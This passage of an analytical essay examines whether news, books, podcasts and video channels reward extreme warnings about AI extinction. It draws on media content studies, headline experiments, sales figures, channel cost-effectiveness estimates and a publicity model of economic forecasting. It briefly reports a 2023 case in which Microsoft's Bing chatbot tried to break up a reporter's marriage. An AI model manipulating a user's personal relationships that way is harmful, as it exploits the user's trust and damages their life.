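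*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American daily newspapers, also describes coverage as cautious and more focused on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures. Coverage was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers.

Coverage of AI became more critical in 2026. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, analysed 6,006 articles from January to June for CARMA, a media-monitoring firm that advises public relations departments. The negative share rose from 13% in 2025 to 28%, while the positive share fell from 57% to 47%. Lawsuits, military uses, misinformation and job losses drove the negative stories. Of the 16 storylines Sanchis tracked, the four most common were productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the arms race with China. "AI as an existential threat" was not among them. The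 sample grew from 37 national markets to 45 between the two years, so some of the shift may come from the change in sample. The data also end before Coxon's resignation post in September.

Company executives still make up most of the commentators in Sanchis's sample: 30% were chief executives and 25% were other senior executives, compared with 14% for academics and 3% for campaign groups and think tanks. But some of the executives warn of extinction themselves. Musk, Altman and Amodei, who have all spoken publicly of catastrophe, received 75% of the coverage of the ten most prominent AI executives. Amodei's share rose from 4% in 2025 to 17%, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026). Sanchis attributes this rise to Anthropic's disputes with the American government over military AI and export controls, so a frightening forecast was not what made him more visible.

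### The case that coverage is alarmist

In her Freethink article, Weiss-Blatt points to memorable coverage such as the June 2023 cover of *Time*, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY" with the letters A and I highlighted, and a headline about evil superhuman robots rising up like the Terminator. She also cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. That is far below the positive shares in the studies of whole articles. This may be partly because headlines are gloomier than the articles beneath them, but the studies also cover different periods and define "positive" differently.

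Another of her examples is a *New York Times* story from February 2023 about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had tried to break up the reporter's marriage. A Microsoft executive called the story one of the most-read in the newspaper's history. That is good evidence that a disturbing story about AI can draw a huge audience. But the story was about one man's strange conversation, and people could enjoy reading it without being interested in human extinction.

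Weiss-Blatt asked several AI journalists why the coverage was so extreme. Matthew Hutson of *The New Yorker* and Ryan Heath, then at Axios, thought that bad news gets more attention. She also quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who argued that sensational stories cost less to produce and often attract more readers. These explanations support the critics' claim about rewards, but Heath also gave a professional motive, which is that congratulating a company doesn't hold anyone accountable.

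Karen Hao, then at *The Wall Street Journal*, thought that AI provokes more extreme feelings than social media because its implications are more extreme. Benj Edwards of *Ars Technica* pointed to people's lifelong exposure to science fiction. If Hao is right, reporters would write alarming stories about AI even if nobody rewarded them for it. The journalists know their trade, but they were giving opinions. The Upworthy experiments offer little evidence that fear in particular brings clicks.

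Weiss-Blatt also complains that reporters rarely mention two overlapping movements behind many of the warnings: rationalism, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and the online forum LessWrong, and effective altruism, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. She says they also rarely name the wealthy donors who have paid for much of the work on AI risk. She wants every story about out-of-control AI to explain who is giving the warning, which ideas shaped it and who funds them.

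That would help readers judge a warning. The same questions apply when a company promises to cure diseases or says its product is safe, and Nielsen complains that reporters often fail to ask them then too.

### Small shares and prominent headlines

Weiss-Blatt and the researchers who count articles can both be right. Nicholas Diakopoulos seems to have held both views. Weiss-Blatt quotes him deploring the "Hollywood-ification" of the public's understanding of AI, and he is one of the three researchers who found existential risks in only a small part of the coverage.

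Suppose a newspaper runs 1,000 articles on AI in a year, and 28 of them mention existential risk, matching the 2.8% in the global sample. It puts 40 of its AI articles on the front page, including ten of the 28. A reader who sees only the front page will find existential risk in one of every four AI articles, although it appears in about one of every 36 that the newspaper runs.

Even a small share of AI coverage can be a large number of stories. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, found that about 10% of stories published by more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026 mentioned AI. If 1,600 outlets each ran 50 stories a day, about 8,000 stories a day would mention AI. If 2.8% of those raised an existential risk, a reader looking for such stories could find about 220 new ones a day.

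To find out whether editors favour extinction claims, a researcher would have to record whether each article appeared on the front page, at the top of the website, or in a phone alert. If a newspaper put 36% of its articles on existential risk on the front page, but only 3% of its other AI articles, that would be strong evidence of special treatment. It would not prove that editors were chasing readers, because a Nobel-winning scientist's warning may deserve the front page. A fair test would compare the placement of that warning with the placement of a reassuring statement from an equally eminent scientist.

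Headlines need separate attention because many people read nothing else. A researcher could check whether a headline states a possibility as a certainty, and whether it is more alarming than the article. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study from the University of Málaga, comes closest to this. It uses newspaper headlines in Europe and the United States to build an index of "AI anxiety", which measures how far they present AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. But a headline about a chatbot with a mind of its own could score highly without mentioning catastrophe, and the index does not show which headlines editors displayed most prominently.

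Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that decisions about whom to quote can reinforce existing hierarchies. CARMA's figures cover the professions of the people quoted but not their beliefs, so they cannot show whether editors favour the most pessimistic experts.

None of the content analyses described here examines placement, headline wording and the views of the people quoted together. The critics' claim about gatekeepers is therefore weak for AI news in general and untested for its most prominent stories. Some close reading suggests that AI news does contain dramatic material. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* studied three newspapers and found that all three compared AI to nuclear weapons or to climate change. It warns against dismissing such coverage as mere hype.

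Changing vocabulary also makes this coverage hard to count. Weiss-Blatt says campaigners have replaced "human extinction" with milder phrases such as "catastrophic dual-use" and "national security". If so, counting mentions of existential risk will miss some of the coverage she objects to. Counting every story about weapons or cyberattacks would include too much, since many people worry about those without expecting human extinction.

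### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics object mainly that the coverage draws attention away from other problems. In *Scientific American* in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused AI companies of using imaginary threats to misdirect regulators. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a *Nature* editorial that June urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff for the view that talk of an imminent takeover diverts the public and regulators from the growing concentration of economic and computing power.

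The argument assumes that concern is limited, so that people who worry more about extinction will worry less about biased software or lost jobs. But reading that AI might destroy humanity could also make someone more suspicious of the whole technology, including the program that screens job applications.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each experiment had four groups. Three read five headlines with short introductions, each group on a different topic: the existential risks of AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The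 New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the average change among people who read the existential headlines.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
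| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (second), not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (second), borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, and with that many tests, some results will look impressive by chance. The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, the headlines increased that concern.

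One result favours the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment should have detected a real effect of that size more easily, because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. It found a small change in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

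In all groups of the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing the immediate harms. Trippenbach and colleagues found similar priorities when they asked Americans which warnings were most compelling. Hoes concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

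The experiments address the complaint about readers better than the complaint about regulators. Participants read five headlines and gave their ratings soon afterwards, whereas the public has seen such headlines for years. Participants could also give every risk a high score, but a legislator with time for one AI bill, or an editor with room for one AI story, has to choose. The editor may drop a story about biased software to run one about extinction without thinking the bias any less serious.

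The content analyses give some reason to doubt that newsrooms have covered extinction at the expense of present harms on a large scale. In the global sample, societal risks appeared in seven times as many articles as existential risks. But that total covers almost three years, so it could hide a few weeks in which coverage of extinction displaced coverage of other subjects. To test this, a researcher would have to check whether coverage of present harms fell below its usual level in the weeks after the May 2023 statement, and fell further than coverage of subjects unrelated to AI.

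## What books, podcasts and video channels reward

Newspapers rarely pay the people they quote, but a book, podcast or video channel can bring a speaker money as well as attention. The clearest commercial test so far of an extreme warning is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that a superhuman AI would wipe out humanity, and call for an immediate halt to its development. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller in September 2025, but American bookshops' sales data suggest it sold fewer than 13,000 hardcover copies in its first two weeks.

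### Books

Publishers choose which authors to back, usually by paying an advance on future royalties. Little, Brown published Yudkowsky and Soares's book on 16 September 2025. It entered the *New York Times* hardcover nonfiction list at number 8, according to The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025). A supporter wrote in a forum post, *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, that it was number 7 on the newspaper's combined print and e-book list.

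Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Bestsellers* (2025) placed Yudkowsky and Soares's book lower that week, at number 13, mostly because its list includes cookbooks and advice books, which *The New York Times* ranks separately. Those took five of the twelve places above it.

The number of copies sold is more informative than a rank, which depends on what else came out that week. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025) gives sales for the top 25 books in the week after the launch, using data from BookScan, which tracks print sales at American retailers. David McCullough's *History Matters*, number 9 in the launch week, sold 5,988 copies in its second week, for a total of 15,205. It had therefore sold 9,217 copies before its second week, so Yudkowsky and Soares's book, four places below it, cannot have sold more than that in the launch week. Their book was not in the top 25 in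 the second week, so it sold at most 3,694 copies, the number sold by the book in 25th place.

The table applies the same subtraction to other books that entered the list in the same week.

| Book | Subject | Copies in launch week | Copies in second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Poems & Prayers* | An actor's poetry | 37,030 | 32,348 |
| *Good Things* | Cooking | 22,435 | 11,775 |
| *The Biblio Diet* | Healthy eating, based on the Bible | 22,188 | 4,332 |
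| *History Matters* | Essays on history | 9,217 | 5,988 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Human extinction | At most 9,217 | At most 3,694 |

These figures exclude e-books, audiobooks and sales outside the United States. They also cover only two weeks, and sales often fall steeply after a launch. Sales of *The Biblio Diet*, for example, dropped by 80%. Still, the book was a modest bestseller. By comparison, Kamala Harris's memoir sold 170,124 copies in its first week.

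Some of the early demand came from people who already agreed with the authors. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares asked supporters to pre-order, explaining that pre-orders count towards first-week sales and so affect a book's place on the bestseller list. A MIRI newsletter, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, promised people who pre-ordered access to two online events with the authors. When the book came out, MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) offered to help reading groups, possibly with free copies. The supporter who announced the *New York Times* ranking said that a large part of the community had "tried really hard" to achieve it. Many authors run such campaigns, but the resulting rank partly measures how committed their existing followers are.

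Sceptical books can sell too. In September 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI Snake Oil*, which criticises exaggerated claims about what AI can do. About a week later, they reported in *FAQ about the book and our writing* that it had sold about 8,000 copies. Yudkowsky and Soares can have sold at most about that many hardcovers in their launch week. But Narayanan and Kapoor's count may include formats and countries that BookScan leaves out, so we can't tell from these figures which book sold better.

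A fair comparison would use BookScan totals for the same number of weeks after each book's publication. It should include *The AI Con*, in which Bender and Hanna accuse the industry of hype, and at least one book with a measured title. "Snake oil" and "con" are accusations of fraud, and the Upworthy results suggest that readers like a villain. If all three books sold well, the reason might only be that readers prefer provocative titles, whether the author predicts extinction or ridicules the prediction.

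A warning about a more familiar danger has sold better and for longer. Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, which argues that smartphones have damaged children's mental health, was in its 78th week on the *New York Times* list when it ranked one place above Yudkowsky and Soares's book. One book is weak evidence, but its ranking is consistent with Seismic's finding that Americans respond more strongly to warnings about children than to warnings about extinction.

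Sales like these bring in little direct income. If a hardcover costs $30 and the authors receive 10%, 13,000 copies earn them $39,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would share this, and Soares said they had worked on the project for over a year. An advance or later sales could have brought them more.

Reputation may have been the larger reward. On Apple Books, the publisher describes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as an instant *New York Times* bestseller and says *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* named it among the best books of 2025. Such honours can lead to interviews and invitations even when a book sells modestly. They depend on critics and editors as well as the public, so they are better evidence of what gatekeepers value than of what most readers want.

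### Video channels

Anyone can start a YouTube channel without a publisher's approval, but someone has to pay for the videos. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, estimated how much viewing AI safety channels produce for each dollar. They wanted to help donors compare channels, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health charities. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

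views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

They calculated it as follows:

1. They collected the number of views and the length of each video from YouTube. Where creators had not supplied their own data, they assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video.
2. They multiplied the minutes by a score for the audience. A random person counts as 1, and someone with more influence, or more likely to work on AI safety, counts for more.
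3. They multiplied by a score for fidelity, which covers how important a message is and how well a video conveys it. The average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety, counts as 1.
4. They multiplied by a score from −1 to 1 for how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear.
5. They divided the result by the cost, including the value of the creators' own time. Income from advertising and sponsors reduced the cost.

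Suppose 100,000 people start a 12-minute video and watch a third of it on average, for a total of 400,000 minutes. Multiplying by scores of 4 for the audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 1 for alignment gives 800,000 adjusted minutes. If the video cost $4,000 to make, that is 200 adjusted minutes per dollar.

By this measure, good channels achieved about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch calculated that paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and that promoting an existing video on YouTube would buy about 8. The last two figures are unadjusted, so part of the gap comes from the scores. The scores also make the estimate a poor measure of public demand, because a video can rank highly by reaching a few programmers with a message that a donor likes, even if most people would never watch it.

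Creators corrected several of the inputs in the comments. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, said the estimate of his viewing time was ten times too low. His figures raised his result from 18 to 160 unadjusted minutes per dollar. Miles objected that Abramovitch and Chen had put his costs at $1 million, although his grants came to about $300,000. He also said they had left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. He calculated that they had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen replied that the $1 million was probably meant to include the value of unpaid work.

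Trazzi also pointed out that the 17 million views listed for the Future of Life Institute's podcast were the total for the institute's whole channel. The podcast itself had about 1 million. The institute's biggest hits were three videos about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, which people can easily picture, and they accounted for roughly 12 million of the remaining views. Trazzi thought they probably had large budgets, so the subject alone may not explain their success.

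Another commenter thought the original measure gave too much weight to long videos, and ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. The table shows the results, which don't include most of the corrections.

| Channel | Content | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok | Short clips, many from other people's interviews | 217 |
| AI in Context | Long video by the careers charity 80,000 Hours | 36 |
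| AI Species | Drew Spartz's videos about AI risk | 35 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | Interviews | 35 (about 2 with the corrected view count) |
| Cognitive Revolution | Interviews | 23 |
| The AI Risk Network | Programmes about AI risk | 8 |
| Robert Miles | Explanations of AI safety | 7 |
| The Inside View | Trazzi's longer interviews and films | 7 |
| Rational Animations | Animated explanations | 5 |
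| Doom Debates | Debates about AI catastrophe | 1 |

Format and production costs matter a lot. Nobody rated how extreme each channel's claims were, so the ranking can't show whether extreme claims helped. The channel with "doom" in its name ranked last, but its host, Liron Shapira, argued that a snapshot is unfair to a young show that may grow quickly.

Advertising income is easier to interpret because it depends on how much people watch, not on what donors think of the message. Spartz reported earning about $4 per 1,000 views on a 10-minute video and about $7 on a 40-minute one, where YouTube could show more advertisements. At those rates, a million views earn $4,000 to $7,000.

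The main AI in Context video cost about $126,000, of which $50,750 was direct spending and about $75,200 was staff time. It had about 4.5 million views, or 36 per dollar, when Abramovitch and Chen collected their data. Advertising at Spartz's rates would have earned $18,000 to $32,000, or 14% to 25% of the cost. The video would have needed 18 million to 31.5 million views to cover the full cost. Rational Animations had spent about $4.4 million across its videos and would have needed 630 million to 1.1 billion views to cover that.

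Sponsors pay more. Spartz estimated that a sponsorship on a long video brings in $30,000 to $70,000 per million views, though he stressed that this is uncertain. At that rate, 4.5 million views would bring in $135,000 to $315,000, enough to cover the cost of the AI in Context video. But sponsors usually agree to pay before anyone knows how popular a video will be, and they may not want their products to appear beside a prediction of human extinction.

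A popular creator with low costs could therefore make a good living from alarming videos, but an elaborate production would struggle without sponsors or donors. Short clips reach many people cheaply but pay badly. Spartz estimated that a view of a short clip is worth between a tenth and a hundredth as much as a view of a long video. Trazzi had asked for $2,000 a week for his TikTok work. At a tenth of Spartz's advertising rates, he would have needed roughly 3 million to 5 million views a week to earn that from ads.

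None of these rates is higher for frightening content, so a calm video should earn about as much per view as an alarming one of the same length with the same audience. If extreme warnings make more money, they must attract more viewers, keep them watching longer, or cost less to produce.

### Podcasts

A podcast's host or producer chooses the guests. The host earns money from advertisements and sponsors, while a guest usually appears for the publicity and may gain followers, readers or donors. So the host has the more direct financial interest in a large audience.

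Cognitive Revolution, an interview show about AI, earns revenue without constantly predicting doom. Abramovitch estimated that over two years it brought in $500,000 and cost $750,000, including a generous allowance for the host's time. He left out Dwarkesh Patel, one of the best-known interviewers of AI researchers, because few of Patel's videos were about AI safety. Chen called Patel perhaps "too successful to be pigeonholed" as an AI safety creator. Abramovitch believed that Patel could charge sponsors a great deal because billionaires and talented students watch him. If he is right, a host can earn a lot from a small audience that sponsors value, and has less need to frighten people to attract a large one.

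Critics mostly complain about guests on much bigger shows, such as *The Joe Rogan Experience*, *The Diary of a CEO* and *Lex Fridman Podcast*. Comparing guests on the same show is better than comparing different shows, because the host and the regular audience stay the same. Fridman, for example, has interviewed both Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who rejects predictions of extinction.

But suppose a pessimist's episode has 6 million views and a sceptic's has 3 million. That gap could exist even if listeners had no preference for pessimism. The pessimist may be more famous and able to draw a larger audience on any subject. The producer may have given the pessimist's episode a title about the end of the world and the sceptic's a vague one. The pessimist's episode may have been online for two years longer, or have come out in a week when AI was in the news. Someone may also have paid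 to promote it.

A researcher could reduce these problems by comparing each episode's audience with those of other episodes the same show released that month, after the same number of days online, and by checking how each guest did on other shows and with other subjects. If a pessimist doubled a show's usual audience when discussing extinction, but not when discussing anything else, that would be much better evidence for the critics than two raw view counts. The result would still apply only to the people hosts invite. It wouldn't show how many people would have listened to calm but little-known researchers whom hosts turned down.

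Even an accurate view count may exaggerate how much of a podcast people hear. Trazzi said that viewers watched about 40% of one of his good 12-minute videos, but that his most popular podcasts averaged only 12%, which is about 14 minutes of a two-hour episode. An alarming title could bring in many people who leave before the guest has explained much.

### Paid promotion

Donors pay for much of the AI safety video that the public sees. Abramovitch and Chen traced about $2.8 million in grants to Rational Animations from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. The channel told them it had received and spent a total of about $4.4 million. Miles received most of his grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk.

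Prizes can also exceed what a film would earn from advertising. Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* won a $20,000 prize and drew about 507,000 views. At $4 to $7 per 1,000 views, advertising would have earned between $2,000 and $3,500. A film-maker comparing those sums would have more reason to please the judges than to maximise views.

Donors may not want the largest audience. According to Trazzi, a video by the channel Siliconversations got 80,000 views and led viewers to send about 2,000 emails to politicians, while a collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had a much larger audience but produced far fewer emails. A campaigner who wants emails would prefer the less popular video, so money from campaigners can encourage different content from money that depends on clicks.

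Grants pay for production, but creators and their backers can also buy views directly. Abramovitch put the price at about 3 cents for a view of some 15 seconds, so $10,000 would buy about 333,000 views. If an episode with that much promotion reaches 400,000 views, only about 67,000 of them may have come from other sources, and an observer who sees only the total might think the episode was a hit.

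Trazzi said that some of the podcasts in the comparison had bought views in this way, and suggested checking their likes. An episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a like rate of 0.25%, which he considered 20 to 40 times too low for an unpromoted video. A low rate suggests that views were bought but doesn't prove it, since some audiences rarely like videos.

Bought views should not count as evidence that the public rewards extreme warnings, because they show that someone was willing and able to pay to promote the warning. Abramovitch saw nothing wrong with them because his calculation counts the cost of advertising against a channel, which is reasonable if a donor only wants to know how to reach people cheaply.

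Production grants distort the evidence of public interest less obviously. Viewers may freely choose a subsidised video, so its views are some evidence of interest. But the video might not exist without the grant, and with grants a channel that loses money can keep publishing for years. Fellowships for creators and grants for journalists can have the same effect. If donors fund fifty channels about extinction and nobody funds channels about modest risks, people who search for videos about AI will find mostly videos about extinction, even if they would have liked both equally.

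An AI company or industry-backed political group also buys attention if it pays influencers to praise the technology or mock its critics. At 3 cents a view, $1 million would buy about 33 million views of confident dismissals, but those views would not show that the public was tired of warnings. The same money spent on influencers' fees could buy more or fewer views, depending on their audiences, but the total would still depend on the sponsor's budget.

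Income from people who choose to pay, or from sponsors who only want customers, is better evidence of demand. Abramovitch treats a channel's advertising and sponsorship revenue as a sign that people want to see its content. He found that two channels with such revenue, AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, were among the most cost-effective. To learn whether extreme claims helped them build their audiences, a researcher would need to compare their more and less alarming videos, leave out any views they had bought, and see which videos attracted new subscribers.

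## How publicity pushes speakers towards extreme positions

Speakers who want attention may make different predictions even if they all believe the same thing. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) showed how this could happen among economists who forecast growth. A forecaster who repeats the common view gets little publicity when it proves right, because most others were right too. One who predicts a slump that few others expect will usually be wrong, but could become famous if the slump arrives.

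### Accuracy and publicity

Economic forecasters help their employers plan, which requires accuracy, and advertise their employers by appearing in the press. Some publications run forecasting contests. *The Wall Street Journal*, for example, gave the most accurate economist in its survey a separate article. Reporters had good reason not to embarrass the losers, who might then stop taking part, so forecasters could gain more publicity from a success than they lost from a failure.

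In the model that Laster and colleagues built, *N* forecasters each predict a number *x*, such as next year's growth rate. They all agree on *f*(*x*), the probability of each outcome, and they know that *n*(*x*) of them are predicting each value. These assumptions remove honest disagreement, so any spread in the forecasts must come from incentives. If the true figure turns out to be *x*₀, a forecaster who predicted *x* earns

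*v* − *s*(*x*₀ − *x*)² + *b* × (share of the publicity)

Here *v* is a fixed sum, *s* is how heavily the employer penalises errors, and *b* is how much of the publicity's value the employer passes on. The publicity is worth *P* in total. Everyone who named the right figure shares it equally, so each of them gets *P*/*n*(*x*) and the others get nothing. Before anyone knows the outcome, a forecaster can expect to earn

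*w*\* − *s*(μ − *x*)² + *bP f*(*x*)/*n*(*x*)

where μ is the mean of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and *w*\* is a constant. The middle term penalises forecasts that are far from the mean. The last term is the chance of being right multiplied by the forecaster's share of the prize.

If employers pay only for accuracy, *b* is zero and the last term disappears. The best forecast is then μ, and everyone makes it.

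If employers pay only for publicity, *s* is zero and forecasters look for the value with the highest *f*(*x*)/*n*(*x*), meaning an outcome that is likely compared with the number of people predicting it. Suppose this ratio is higher for 3% growth than for 2%. Some forecasters will switch from 2% to 3%, which makes 3% more crowded and lowers its ratio. They stop switching only when the ratio is the same everywhere. Since the probabilities add up to 1 and the forecasters to *N*, this means that

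*n*(*x*) = *N f*(*x*)

The share of forecasters who publicly predict each outcome therefore matches the probability they all assign to it. If they all think 2% growth is the most likely outcome but see a one-in-twenty chance of a recession, one in twenty of them will predict a recession.

Most employers want some accuracy and some publicity. If we measure *x* from the mean, so that μ is zero, the number of forecasters at each value is *P f*(*x*)/(*k* + *rx*²). Here *r* is *s*/*b*, the weight on accuracy compared with publicity, and *k* is a constant that makes the numbers add up to *N*. A higher *r* draws forecasters towards the mean. If employers differ in how they weigh the two, the forecasters who depend most on publicity take the most extreme positions.

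Forecasters take extreme positions in both directions, however. If too many predict a boom, predicting a slump becomes more profitable, and some of them switch. When the probabilities are symmetric around the mean, the average forecast is still correct. Competition for publicity in this model makes forecasts more varied but no gloomier on average, so it can't by itself produce the excess of pessimism that critics of AI coverage describe. That would require audiences who prefer gloom, or editors who book guests only from the pessimistic end.

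### Twenty years of growth forecasts

Laster and colleagues tested the model on *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that publishes dozens of professional forecasts each month and honours the most accurate forecaster at an annual dinner. They took all 1,197 forecasts of the next year's American growth from the December issues of 1976 to 1995 and sorted the forecasters by type of employer. They expected industrial corporations, which mainly use forecasts for planning, to stay closest to the consensus (the average forecast), and independent forecasters, who need publicity to find clients, to stray furthest from it.

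| Type of forecaster | Average distance from the consensus, in percentage points of growth |
|---|---|
| Industrial corporations | 0.37 |
| Banks | 0.41 |
| Firms that build economic models | 0.43 |
| Others, such as government agencies and insurers | 0.45 |
| Securities firms | 0.52 |
| Independent forecasters | 0.82 |

If the consensus was 2.5%, a typical corporate economist would have predicted about 2.1% or 2.9%, and a typical independent about 1.7% or 3.3%. The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in direction. As the model predicts, independents were not consistently more pessimistic or more optimistic than the others.

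The model also offers an answer to the old puzzle of why forecasters depart from the consensus. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records. Anyone could look it up, so a forecaster who cared only about accuracy could have copied it.

But the evidence for a publicity motive is indirect, as Laster and colleagues acknowledge. The economists Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann suggested that forecasters ignore the consensus because they are overconfident. Economists with unusual opinions may also be more likely to leave a corporation and set up on their own, in which case independents' forecasts would differ even if nobody adjusted a forecast to get attention. Following the same economists as they moved between employers would help to separate this selection effect from a publicity motive.

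### One hundred commentators

The pure publicity case is easy to apply to a yes-or-no question. Suppose 100 commentators all believe that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years, one that most people would survive. Each must publicly predict either catastrophe or safety, and those who are right will share publicity worth *P*.

By the formula, 10 of them predict catastrophe and 90 predict safety. Each of the 10 has a 10% chance of winning a tenth of the prize, and each of the 90 has a 90% chance of winning a ninetieth of it. Both chances are worth *P*/100, or $10,000 if the prize is $1 million, so nobody gains by switching.

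If only five people predicted catastrophe, each would expect $20,000, while each of the other 95 would expect about $9,500, so some of the 95 would switch to predicting catastrophe. If 20 people predicted catastrophe, each would expect only $5,000, and some would go back to predicting safety.

An outsider listening to these commentators would think they disagreed fiercely, because ten sound certain of disaster and ninety sound certain that nothing will happen. In private, all of them hold the same moderate view. The outsider could still work out that view, a 10% chance of disaster, from the share of commentators who predict it. If a television producer invited one person from each side, viewers would no longer see that share.

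Even a small penalty for error would greatly reduce the number of commentators who predict catastrophe. If each lost about $13,000 for a wrong prediction, only five would predict it, because those who did would have a 90% chance of being wrong. If accuracy were all that mattered and commentators could state any probability, all 100 would say 10%.

### Extinction and the missing prize

Laster and colleagues did not apply their model to AI or human extinction. The extension that follows is an argument rather than a finding.

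Suppose the catastrophe in the example would kill everyone. Commentators who predicted it would have an expected prize of zero, because if they were right, nobody would be left to praise or hire them. Predicting safety would still offer a 90% chance of winning a share of *P*, so all 100 commentators would predict safety. The original model therefore implies that nobody who cares only about publicity would ever predict extinction.

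Some people do predict the end of the world, so either they have other motives or their reward comes earlier. Bets on the end of the world have the same problem, because a pessimist who wins cannot collect. The economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the idea of extinction by AI fanciful, avoids this by paying the pessimist first. In 2017 he paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced the same bet with a second pessimist, paying $250 for a promise of $500.

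A podcast guest who predicts extinction gets attention in advance, just as Yudkowsky got money in advance for his bet. But if the world survives, Yudkowsky has to repay twice what he received, while the guest keeps the followers and the book sales. The guest may lose some credibility, but only if the prediction had a date, and many warnings have none.

Once the reward comes before the outcome, the probability of the outcome drops out of the calculation. Let *D*(*x*) be the share of the audience's attention that goes to position *x*, and suppose the speakers who take that position divide it equally. Speakers who want only attention will move until everyone gets the same amount, which happens when

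*n*(*x*) = *N D*(*x*)

This is the earlier result with audience demand in place of probability. Suppose audiences give 45% of their attention to people who say catastrophe is nearly certain, 45% to people who say the danger is imaginary, and 10% to people who say the risk is about one in ten. The 100 commentators will then split 45, 45 and 10, whatever they believe. Even if new evidence persuaded all of them that the risk was 1%, the split would stay the same unless audience demand also changed.

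Honest speakers would get less attention in such a market. If 60 of the 100 speakers said what they believed, that the chance of catastrophe is one in ten, they would share 10% of the attention and get about 0.17% each. The other 40 would divide evenly between the two extremes and get 2.25% each, more than 13 times as much.

The numbers in this example are invented, and different ones would give a different result. If audiences gave only 2% of their attention to near-certain catastrophe, two commentators would predict it. No one has measured what audiences of AI news want in this way. Upworthy's readers slightly avoided fearful words, and Americans in Seismic's survey found extinction the least compelling of six warnings, so it is far from established that the public strongly wants predictions of extinction.

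The extension also overstates how flexible speakers are. Someone who switched from dismissing the danger to predicting extinction because fewer people held the second position would look ridiculous. Attention isn't shared equally either, since a few famous people get most of it. And many speakers care more about being right or preventing a disaster than about being heard.

Laster and colleagues came closest to this idea with their "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the rotating card files in which journalists kept their contacts. It holds that forecasters get publicity for extreme views, whether or not those views prove correct, because journalists and business people want to hear the best and worst cases. A forecaster might then build a reputation as a permanent optimist or pessimist so that reporters know whom to call. Under this hypothesis, a forecaster who strays from the consensus should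 always stray in the same direction. Laster and colleagues' main model covers a single period and makes no prediction about this.

Many well-known commentators on AI are consistently alarmed or consistently dismissive. This pattern fits the Rolodex hypothesis and sincere belief equally well, since someone who thinks that superhuman AI would kill everyone has no reason to alternate between alarm and optimism.

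### What bets and scoring rules can add

Critics sometimes treat betting as a test of sincerity. Caplan says he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last few years, and argues that believers who took their view seriously would. This argument has some force against a person who is sure the world will end by 2030, but little against someone who puts the risk at 10% or 20% with no date, because that person will most likely have to repay the loan.

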